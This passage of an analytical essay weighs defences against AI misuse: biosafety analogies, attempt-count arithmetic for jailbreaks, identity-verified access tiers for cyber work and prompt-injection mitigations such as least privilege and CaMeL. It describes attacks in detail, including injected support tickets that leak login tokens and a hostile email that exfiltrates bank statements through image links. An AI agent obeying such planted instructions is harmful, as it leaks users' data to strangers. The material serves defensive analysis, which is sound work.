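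Under the old levels, Anthropic also promised to pause development when safety measures fell behind. It dropped that general promise but kept commitments to delay in narrower cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Anthropic still uses thresholds, and they can affect what it does, but a level number no longer determines in advance which controls a future model needs. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic determined, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Later that month, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve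 safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### A mask works on size

The other comparison, which likens the message to a microbe, depends on how filters work. A mask catches particles in a mesh of fibres. Larger particles hit the fibres because they cannot follow the air around them, and very small ones drift into the fibres at random. Particles in between, a few tenths of a micrometre across or slightly less, get through most easily. A laboratory can therefore test a mask with particles of about that size and expect it to catch a larger share of particles of any other size.

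A virus cannot get past a mask's filter by looking like something else. It may travel in a larger or smaller droplet, but the filter test covers both. Masks that fit badly leak at the edges, so real protection is often lower than the test result. But these leaks depend on how the mask fits the wearer's face, and the virus cannot search for them.

A hostile message has no property like size. Take a fraudulent letter to a pensioner. It can be long or short, polite or blunt, in English or in Welsh. Its harm lies in what the reader will do after reading it, and a genuine letter from a bank may use nearly the same words. The filter has to go by features that usually accompany harm, and the fraudster can change many of them while keeping the purpose. Nor can a tester try the filter at its worst point, because nobody knows where in the space of possible messages that point is. (Whether any filter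 could close this gap even in theory is a further question.)

Some attacks do have a fixed property at a later step, such as the address to which the mail assistant would send the bank statements. If that address belongs to a stranger, rewording the hidden instruction does not make it one of the user's contacts. In this respect, a permission limit that allows mail only to contacts is more like a mask than an input filter is, although the filter seems more similar at first.

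### Trial and error, with and without a purpose

Microbes get past defences through mutation and selection. Copies of a virus differ slightly by accident, and the ones that spread better leave more descendants. A virus particle caught in a mask leaves none, and no information about the mask reaches the particles that follow.

An attacker learns from failed attempts. If a chatbot refuses a request and explains that it cannot discuss a certain chemical, he knows which word to avoid next time. But a clear explanation also helps an honest student who phrased a question badly, and removing it would take away that help. Anthropic now says it expects its protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons to hold up, but that it cannot make guarantees when facing "continually adaptive attackers".

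The contrast with evolution is less sharp when software searches for adversarial inputs. A program can vary a message and keep the versions that do best, without understanding why they work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for jailbreaks in the company's classifiers. The goal was to find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses) could find together. Anthropic compared the system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026, and reported in October that it had reached the goal.

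That is the company's judgment of its own system, and the company knows more about its classifiers than an outsider does. Still, if a defender can automate the search, a well-funded attacker can presumably automate some of it too. The attacker's program may work as blindly as natural selection, but the attacker chooses what it selects for, and the program doesn't have to wait for people to become infected, as the evolution of a human pathogen does.

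### Copies of the attack and copies of the target

A flu virus has to grow in the body of each person it infects, but a working jailbreak only has to be copied. If the person who finds one posts it online, thousands of people can paste it into a chatbot the same day, even if they lack the skill to find one themselves.

Everyone who uses a given version of a chatbot sends requests to the same model. Its answers vary somewhat because most services choose words partly at random, but an adversarial input that works in one conversation will often work in another. By contrast, people's immune systems differ, partly because they have had different infections, so even a dangerous virus makes some people very ill and leaves others nearly untouched.

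When Anthropic revised its security rules in May 2025, it reasoned that the biological and chemical threat would come mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It judged that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft of the model to lead to such use.

Copying also helps the defender, because an operator can install a new filter for every user at once, whereas a vaccination campaign has to reach people one at a time. For this reason, Anthropic's 2024 plan included retraining its classifiers on newly found attacks. The harm from a jailbreak depends heavily on how long it circulates before the operator discovers it and fixes the weakness.

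### What a dose means

Microbiologists can estimate how much a mask helps with the exponential dose-response model:

P = 1 − exp(−r d)

Here P is the probability of infection, d is the average number of microbes a person takes in, and r is the probability that any one of them survives the body's defences and starts an infection. The formula assumes that each microbe acts independently and that the actual number taken in varies at random around d. On average, r d microbes then start an infection. The probability that none does is exp(−r d), so the probability that at least one does is P = 1 − exp(−r d).

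If r is 0.01 and someone breathes in an average dose d of 10 microbes, then r d is 0.1 and the risk is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent. A mask that stops nine microbes out of ten reduces d to 1 and the risk to about 1.0 per cent. The tenfold drop in dose cuts the risk almost tenfold because 1 − exp(−x) is very close to x when x is small.

The same mask reduces the risk much less at high doses. A person who breathes in 1,000 microbes without a mask is practically certain to be infected. Wearing the mask cuts the dose to 100, but the risk is still 63 per cent. The formula correctly predicts that a mask that nearly eliminates the risk on a bus may be inadequate in a room full of coughing patients.

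An attacker can offset an improvement in a message filter by making more attempts. Suppose attempts are the dose, r is the chance that an attempt gets through, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. An attacker who makes 10 attempts has about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one success, as in the first example. If the operator improves the filter so that only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, his chance with 10 attempts drops to about 1 per cent, but with 100 attempts it is 9.5 per cent again. A program may make the 90 extra attempts in a few minutes. How difficult they are for him depends on rate limits and on whether anyone notices.

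The biological model assumes that every microbe has the same chance, r, of causing an infection. An attacker who reads each refusal can raise r, his chance of getting past the filter, as he goes. Once he has found a wording that works, r for that wording may be close to 1. But sending a firmly blocked message another thousand times may achieve nothing, because the attempts are not independent.

Finally, P measures whether a person becomes infected at all, which makes sense because a second microbe adds little once the first has caused the disease. But counting a universal jailbreak as one failure understates the harm.

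The formula remains useful where nobody is choosing the dose, as when honest users come across dangerous content by accident. If a filter catches nine out of ten such cases, about a tenth of the harm remains, and the users will not respond by trying ten times as hard. Prompt injection falls between accidental exposure and a direct attack. An attacker who plants text on thousands of web pages may never see which assistants followed it, so he learns less than someone who is talking to the chatbot. But if he can open an account with the same assistant, he can practise on it first.

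### Resistance, theft and contagion

Biologists could fairly object that this makes microbes look too passive. Bacteria adapt to antibiotics, sometimes within a single patient's treatment. They can also pass resistance genes to other bacteria, including other species, somewhat as people share jailbreaks on a forum. Clones also share vulnerabilities. Most internationally traded bananas come from genetically near-identical plants, and one strain of fungus threatens plantations on several continents.

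The objection is right that adaptation and copying are not unique to AI. Operators can learn from doctors' experience with drug resistance that a defence that works now will wear out, and that using it everywhere may speed this up. The usual medical response is harder to transfer. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. If one bacterium in a hundred million resists the first drug, and one in a hundred million resists the second, only one in 10 million billion resists both, provided the two mutations are independent. Two filters may fail for the same reason, and an attacker can deliberately search for that shared weakness.

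A better objection is that the comparison should be with biosecurity rather than biosafety. Biosafety aims to prevent accidents with microbes from harming people, while biosecurity guards microbes against theft and misuse and assumes an intelligent opponent from the start. BMBL covers laboratory biosecurity in a separate section, as ABSA International's summary shows. In the United States, laboratories that hold the most dangerous microbes must register with the government, which runs background checks on staff before they may handle them.

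Protective suits and inward airflow do not stop someone who is allowed into a laboratory and means harm. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army laboratory scientist who had access to anthrax through his work, though he died before any trial.

Anthropic's policy has moved towards biosecurity, though it doesn't use the word. Its latest version distinguishes dangers partly by who the opponent is. For known kinds of biological weapon, the opponents are individuals or groups with a basic technical education. For new kinds, they are teams with millions of dollars and recently trained scientists, and for the most capable AI they include teams backed by leading states. Virologists, by contrast, would not consider an opponent when assigning Marburg virus to a biosafety level.

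Biosecurity is the better guide to handling untrusted users, but it protects scarce physical materials. A laboratory can lock up its vials and count them every evening, and a developer can guard a model's weights in much the same way. Nobody can lock up hostile messages, because anyone who can type can write one.

The last objection is that some prompt injections do spread like infections. An injection can contain an instruction to send the same text to other agents, which spread it further if they obey. Researchers have published models of this process that borrow from epidemiology, where the central quantity is the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. If every affected agent writes to 20 others and one in ten of them obeys, the number is 2, and cases double with each round. A permission limit that lets each agent write to only 5 others reduces the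 number to 0.5, and the outbreak soon dies out.

The biological arithmetic applies to AI surprisingly well, and it shows that permission limits can reduce a message's spread even when every filter fails. But the average of one in ten recipients obeying can mislead, as a filter's average miss rate can. A tenth of all agents might run on one model that always obeys the message, and the rest on models that never do. In a company that uses only the vulnerable model, all 20 recipients would obey, so the reproduction number would be 20. A limit of 5 recipients would reduce it to 5, and the message would keep spreading.

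## How much do identity checks and tiered access prevent?

Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether a flaw in a hospital's booking software would let someone read patient records. One runs the hospital's computers and wants to know if the repair can wait until Monday, and the other wants to steal the records. Both may type the same words, so a filter that checks only the text must either block both the employee and the thief or let both through.

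*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that judging content alone cannot settle dual-use cases. Users can explain who they are, but a thief can falsely claim to work for a hospital. An access barrier relies instead on evidence from outside the conversation, such as a passport or an employer's confirmation.

Attackers can exploit this dilemma by splitting a harmful request into questions that seem harmless, which researchers call a decomposition attack. In Wybitul's example, a model should refuse to suggest ways to modify a virus so that the immune system misses it, so the attacker asks instead which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A student might ask the same thing before an exam, and a model that refused every question of this kind would be useless to that student. With enough such questions, the attacker may be able to piece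 the answer together.

### Matching credentials to answers

Wybitul proposes checking users' credentials only when the answer requires it. A classifier sorts each answer into a category, such as everyday programming or advanced virology, and software then checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. Ordinary answers need no credentials, and plainly harmful ones are forbidden to everyone. For the answers in between, a user might have to belong to a recognised research institution. The operator would publish the requirements so that people could get their credentials in advance.

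One proposal would start by restricting access to three subjects: advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. Users who wanted access would need an institutional email address and confirmation from a representative of the institution. Existing identity-verification companies would do the checks. When the classifier was confident that an answer fell within a restricted subject, an unverified user would get a refusal that named the missing credential. In borderline cases the model would answer, and the operator would keep a record for later review.

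This makes classification easier, because the classifier no longer has to infer the user's intent. It only has to identify the topic, such as advanced virology, which is mostly clear from the text. But the classifier is still a soft control, and it determines when the hard control applies. An attacker who finds a wording that the classifier labels as everyday biology avoids the credential check.

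Wybitul proposes building the classifier into the model. A separate classifier has to be quick, so it is often less capable than the model, and an attacker may find a cipher that only the model can read. Wybitul would add a small module that learns only from examples of the restricted subject, and a gate that learns to switch the module on when a question needs it. Software would check the user's credentials whenever the gate switched the module on. The training method, gradient routing, has produced specialised modules in smaller models, but Wybitul presents this use of it as theory. He tested no part of the framework, so the phrase "will solve" in his title is a prediction.

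### Deciding who counts as a defender

Cybersecurity is a good test of identity checks and tiered access because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A security team that has found many flaws in its software may have to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) to learn which flaws to fix first.

Some policy researchers therefore recommend "differential access", deliberately giving defenders an advantage as well as keeping attackers out. They would offer the least risky capabilities to everyone and help defenders adopt them. Riskier capabilities would go to verified users under monitoring, and the most dangerous would go to a handful of organisations. An applicant's level of access would depend on how much an attack on it would harm others and how well it could keep a dangerous tool from leaking.

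Those two criteria often conflict. A rural hospital matters a great deal to its patients but may have no security staff. One proposed scheme would avoid this conflict by having the model's operator, perhaps a government, keep the model and test other organisations' systems for them. The hospital would get a list of flaws in its systems without logging in to the model.

### Anthropic's three tiers

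Anthropic began with tight limits on access. In April 2026, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

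Meanwhile, the company ran a separate programme that loosened the safeguards on its less powerful models for vetted security teams. On 6 October it merged the two programmes, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers of the merged programme.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
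|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Also authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

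All three tiers include the same models, with different safeguards. Extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage remain forbidden in every tier. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission) gets no extra help with biology.

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, it also needs evidence that the work is real. A small testing firm, for example, can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't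 enough. An impostor could still meet these requirements, but would have to register a business a year in advance and find two certified testers willing to help.

Anthropic also wants approved accounts to be hard to steal. Defense Access requires a second proof of identity at login, and programs that log in with a key must get a new one at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login method must also resist phishing (tricking people into entering their details on a fake page), and long-lived keys will no longer work. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

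Some of these rules are enforced much more strictly than others. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console has more users than it was approved for, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down. But the background checks rely on the organisation's own attestation.

Finally, participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic plans to let other participants store the data in cloud systems they control.

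### Fifty trials per tier

Anthropic tested the tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyberattack. The model attempted each challenge five times under each set of safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, the safeguards for users outside the programme blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. Those for Defense Access blocked 46 trials at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, no trials were blocked and 34 succeeded.

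ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time with no safeguards, compared with 68 per cent under Red Team Access. On these challenges, an approved red team was in effect using an unguarded model. That tier still has other safeguards, such as blocks on deploying ransomware, but these challenges did not trigger them.

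The difference between the tiers is far too large to be chance, but the exact rates are less certain. If the true success rate without access were p, the probability of no successes in 50 independent trials would be (1 − p)^50, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 6 per cent. But five attempts at the same challenge are unlikely to be independent. If they always had the same result, the test would contain only ten trials, and the same calculation would allow a success rate of up to 26 per cent. Similarly, the four successes under Defense Access might mean that 8 per cent of all such attacks get through, or that one challenge out of ten is easy to complete without triggering the classifiers.

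A harder problem is that nobody in the test had to get past the reviewers. Suppose an impostor's chance of approval is c, his chance of success with access is s, and his chance without it is m. His overall chance is then

P = c·s + (1 − c)·m

The test estimates s at 0.68 for Red Team Access and m at about 0, so P is roughly 0.68c. If reviewers approve one impostor in a hundred, an impostor's chance of success is about 0.7 per cent. If they approve one in five, it rises to nearly 14 per cent. The filters are equally effective in both cases. The difference comes from c, the share of impostors approved, which the test does not measure.

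The value of m is also less well established than 50 blocks out of 50 may suggest. Neither report mentions anyone disguising the requests, though a real attacker would try to, and Anthropic ran the test itself, on its own safeguards. The results are convincing evidence that Anthropic can give different groups very different help from one model, but they provide little evidence about whether the right people are in each group.

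A drawback of the scheme is that the classifiers that blocked the 50 trials would presumably also have blocked an honest penetration tester who sent the same prompts without approval.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, now called Daybreak Trusted Access. It has a Blue tier for work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, and a Red tier for advanced security assessments. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Both companies reserve offensive work for organisations, presumably because organisations have more to lose and are easier to trace.

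OpenAI varies the model as well as the safeguards. Blue users meet fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra they get the same safeguards as everyone else. Red organisations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model unavailable to ordinary customers, but need further approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. Even after approval, someone has to enable the looser safeguards for an approved group or project, and in OpenAI's Codex app they stay off until the user switches them on. Employees can therefore keep the usual cyber safeguards on for ordinary tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet.

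OpenAI's login rules for individuals are stricter than Anthropic's. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI uses a government ID check and "know-your-customer" checks like those at banks. Since 1 October 2026, OpenAI has also required a physical security key, a device holding a secret that can't be copied. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. A thief who learns the user's password still can't log in without the device. The user could lend the key to a friend but couldn't post it on a forum, so sharing access is far slower than with a password.

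### June 2026: barriers by nationality and approval

In June the Trump administration imposed a cruder access barrier by ordering Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models it had just released. These were Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, so US customers lost access too. A company that has never asked for its customers' nationality would find it hard to block only foreign nationals at short notice.

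A passport check could have narrowed the barrier, but nationality would still be a poor guide to intentions. The rule as written would shut out a Canadian hospital's security team and admit an American extortionist. It makes more sense against foreign governments, and worries about Chinese access to Mythos lay behind the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). But a foreign intelligence service is more capable than most attackers of passing the check using an American's identity.

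On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved by name, about 20 at first, and said this should not become "the long-term default". Hours later Anthropic announced that it could restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

Releasing the more dangerous model first can make sense because the risk depends on who has a model as well as on what it can do, and officials can vet a small group of organisations more easily than the general public. The companies' own tiers follow the same reasoning, but in this case the government chose the members.

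Nobody knows whether the restrictions prevented any attacks, because there is no way to count attacks that might have happened with the models online. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought there was little to prevent. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic, and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose. Stamos has a commercial interest in the question as an executive at an AI security company, but nearly 150 security leaders signed the open letter he organised against the restrictions. If he is right, the restrictions mainly kept defenders from using the models while attackers used others.

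However, OpenAI acknowledged that Sol might carry unforeseen risks when combined with other tools, and a few weeks of testing with known customers is a reasonable way to look for them. That is a reason for a short delay with a stated end, but not for a rule that depends on nationality or for shutting down a model already in public use without saying what would bring it back.

The wider restrictions were temporary. OpenAI now lists GPT-5.6 Sol among its earlier mainline models, with standard safeguards for people outside Daybreak.

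### What exclusion costs

The best evidence that access is valuable comes from Anthropic's Glasswing partners, who had access and found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic believes the true number is much higher. More than 33,000 of the flaws found by partners and by Anthropic's own scans have been rated critical or high severity.

However, these figures count flaws found, and fewer than half the partners said how many they had repaired. The figures come from 33 reports by organisations that sorted their findings differently. They also don't show how many flaws the same teams would have found with an ordinary model. Still, if even a tenth of the discoveries depended on restricted access, each month of waiting delays the discovery of thousands of flaws by a month.

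Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview before it expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Lobbying favours applicants who can afford it, and so does selecting applicants by importance. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting by importance is a defensible way to allocate a scarce and dangerous tool, but an attack on a rural hospital would affect far fewer people than that.

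Defense Access now admits much smaller defenders, including individual researchers. An independent bug bounty hunter can apply for it, but cannot get Red Team Access, however good their record is. In Anthropic's test, the Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 of 50 multistage attacks. Much bug bounty work doesn't require such attacks, but the hunter may have trouble when a company asks for proof that a flaw is serious.

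Anthropic also allows something close to testing as a service. A security firm can apply to use the models on a customer's systems if its own staff operate the model and the customer sees only the finished report. The hospital could hire such a firm, but would have to pay for the testing.

Verification also reduces users' privacy. They hand over identity documents, and Anthropic may retain a record of their work. For a penetration tester, this might include a list of ways to break into a client's network. Wybitul accepts reduced privacy and unequal access as drawbacks of his proposal and hopes that better verification will lessen them. The privacy loss from data retention seems harder to lessen, because the operator cannot investigate misuse it has no record of. Storing the data on the customer's own cloud systems may help, provided the customer cannot delete it without the operator knowing.

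Anthropic lists its evidence requirements clearly, but meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. In October Anthropic also said that it considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone will pass the capabilities on or compel access to them, and whether the applicant's customers are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. An applicant cannot easily predict how a reviewer will weigh these factors. OpenAI's support staff cannot tell rejected individuals which checks they failed, and its scheme is unavailable in some regions.

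Some criteria may be deliberately vague, since an impostor can prepare for published ones. But requirements such as a certificate or a year of trading are useful because they are hard to fake even when everyone knows about them. A secret requirement protects the scheme only until someone works it out, and honest applicants cannot plan for it.

The government's approvals were even less clear. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in June that officials were choosing customers with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty about a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies advanced models before their public release. An applicant rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days or try OpenAI. If the government keeps one list for every AI company, a rejected applicant can't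 turn to another provider.

### Approved users as the weak point

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. OpenAI forbids approved users to share or resell access, or to pass outsiders' requests through an approved account. Without such a ban, one dishonest customer could set up a website that passes strangers' requests through his account and charge them for access with looser safeguards. All the requests would appear to be his. The ban is an administrative control, and detecting a breach means noticing that one account's requests seem to come from many people. Attackers can also open many accounts of their own, which is mainly a problem for rate limits.

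The check can also go wrong. OpenAI acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. It did not say whether the fault had let in anyone who should have been refused. Even if it hadn't, some legitimate users lost their access.

These problems grow as a scheme succeeds and admits more people. As an invented example, suppose that each year one approved person in 10,000 misuses the access or loses control of the account. Forty organisations with 25 users each would produce one such case every ten years on average, while a thousand organisations with 75 users each would produce seven or eight a year. This is why Anthropic limits the size of the upper tiers, and why a scheme that works for a small group may not work as well once it admits everyone who deserves access.

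Monitoring can catch some of these people afterwards, and knowing that the operator has their passport details and their prompts probably deters others. It won't deter a stranger who plants a prompt injection, because the stranger never had to apply for access. Security professionals study malicious files and websites, so their AI assistants are especially likely to read hostile text. If an approved tester's assistant follows an instruction hidden in such a file, it does so with the tester's credentials and with looser safeguards than an ordinary user's assistant would have.

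## Can limits on what the system may touch make hostile input harmless?

Prompt injection gets around the login because the assistant itself fetches the stranger's text and reads it with its user's permissions.

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software teams, describes an attack on a company that automatically copies support requests from the public into Jira, the program where its developers track their work. Using only the support form, an attacker submits a request with instructions to find any long strings beginning with "eyj", as a common type of login token does, and list them in a comment. When a developer has an AI assistant look through the Jira tickets, the assistant may find the tokens and post them where the public can read them.

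### Why a model has no boundary between instructions and data

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving databases commands. Suppose a website asks for a surname and pastes it into a command to find that customer. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead may get every customer's record.

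Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the surname to the database separately. The database then treats the second part as a surname, even if it looks like a command.

A language model has no separate input for untrusted data. Software joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the fetched email into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give the user's instructions priority. Both measures make the model less likely to follow an instruction planted in the email, but neither guarantees that it won't.

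David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an injection can do anything the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If they can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

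### Four ways to cut permissions

The oldest rule is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs permission to read messages but not to delete them.

Each tool should also check requests independently. Otherwise the mail program, the calendar and the file store may accept any request from a logged-in assistant, including one unrelated to the user's task. The Frontier Model Forum reports that existing standards for connecting agents to tools let users grant permissions task by task, or grant one-time access to sensitive information. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, where the agent works without the user's credentials.

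A third measure is to require a person's approval before the agent does something irreversible, such as paying a bill.

The last rule forbids any agent from having access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world all at once. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An email agent could comply by reading only mail from trusted senders, seeing only part of the inbox, or writing only to approved recipients.

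David C describes a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can send the user a message but cannot search her mailbox, so an assistant that has just read the stranger's message could not search the mailbox either.

### One hostile email

Suppose the assistant that answers the landlord's mail can read the user's whole mailbox, write to anyone, delete messages and load images from the web. If it obeys the stranger's hidden line, he gets her bank statements. Worse, he could ask an online shop to reset her password, have the assistant forward him the reset link, and then have it delete the shop's message.

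The table removes one permission at a time and leaves the others in place.

| Permission removed | What the stranger loses | What he can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail from strangers | His usual way in | Write from the hacked account of someone she knows |
| Reading older mail | Bank statements from past months | Steal what arrived this morning, or send fraudulent letters in her name |
| Writing to people outside her contacts | Direct delivery of the statements | Leak them through an image link, or ask her friends for money |
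| Loading images from the web | The image link | Have the statements mailed to him |
| Deleting mail | A way to destroy messages and hide his tracks | Steal the statements |
| Sending mail without her approval | Any message she reads and refuses | Use the image link, or hope she approves without reading |

The image link works because a web address can carry data. If the assistant loads an image whose address ends in her account number, the server that supplies the image can record the number. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers have built checks to stop agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already in a public index. An address made up to carry one person's account number wouldn't be in that index.

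No single row makes the message harmless. Blocking both outside recipients and image links protects the statements much better, provided the assistant has no other way to send data out, such as a calendar invitation or a shared document. The combination rule would not prevent the deletions, though, because the assistant can follow an instruction to empty the mailbox without sending anything out.

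Each removal also takes away something useful. A job offer, for example, may come from a stranger.

Splitting a task into sessions with different access can let the system do more of it. *Agentic AI and Security* suggests that a programmer with a difficult bug use one session to examine the code and write a list of questions, a second with only web access to research them, and a third to fix the bug. A person reads the file that passes from each session to the next. This review is essential because a hostile web page could plant an instruction in the research results, which the third session would read while it has access to the code.

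### How CaMeL keeps the plan away from the data

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the assistant into a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, builds on this idea. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) uses the example of a request to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered.

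1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program to find the notes, extract the name and the address, fetch the document and send it.
2. A special interpreter (software that carries out a program line by line) fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the name and the address in a fixed format.
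4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the notes inherits their label.
5. Before each use of a tool, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels. It might allow mail only to trusted addresses and ask the user about any other.

The attacker cannot add a step, because the privileged model finished the plan before anything read the notes, but he can still make the quarantined model return his own address instead of Bob's. The 2023 proposal did not prevent this, and the labels and policies are meant to. The design resembles a parameterised query, with software around the models keeping instructions separate from data.

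CaMeL assumes that the user's request, the operator's instructions and some of the tools can be trusted, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that an attacker can use social engineering to get text into the request itself. If the user pastes in a paragraph from a hostile email, for example, the privileged model treats it as the user's own words.

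Someone must also write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect firms with hundreds of tools to accumulate duplicated and inconsistent rules.

### What it costs in finished tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines prompt injections with 97 harmless tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel. According to Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, CaMeL solves 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. (Tallam and Miller give 67 per cent, perhaps from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.)

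A loss of seven points would be small, but later tests found larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their own set-up, which may explain some of the difference.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. A usefulness figure for CaMeL therefore means little without a description of the policies.

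Agents also complete fewer harmless tasks under other designs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested the policy of FIDES, a related system that forbids consequential actions once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. Agents completed 33.2 per cent of harmless tasks under that policy and 62.5 per cent under a looser one based on where data came from. With only AgentDojo's built-in defence, they completed 83.7 per cent.

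*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much CaMeL reduces performance in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. The policy checks were off, so the figures mostly reflect the effect of fixing the plan in advance. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five AI models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. For example, if the instructions are in an email attachment, a planner that hasn't read the email may not have included a step to open it.

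Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have this problem at every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose planner writes branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner. The system retained up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

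An agent that can do anything a user might ask can also do most things an attacker might ask, so some designs deliberately limit what the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs explicitly prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Is the stronger design worth it?

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured security on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. The rate without CaMeL varied widely between models: 36.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and zero in 949 attempts for GPT-5.5.

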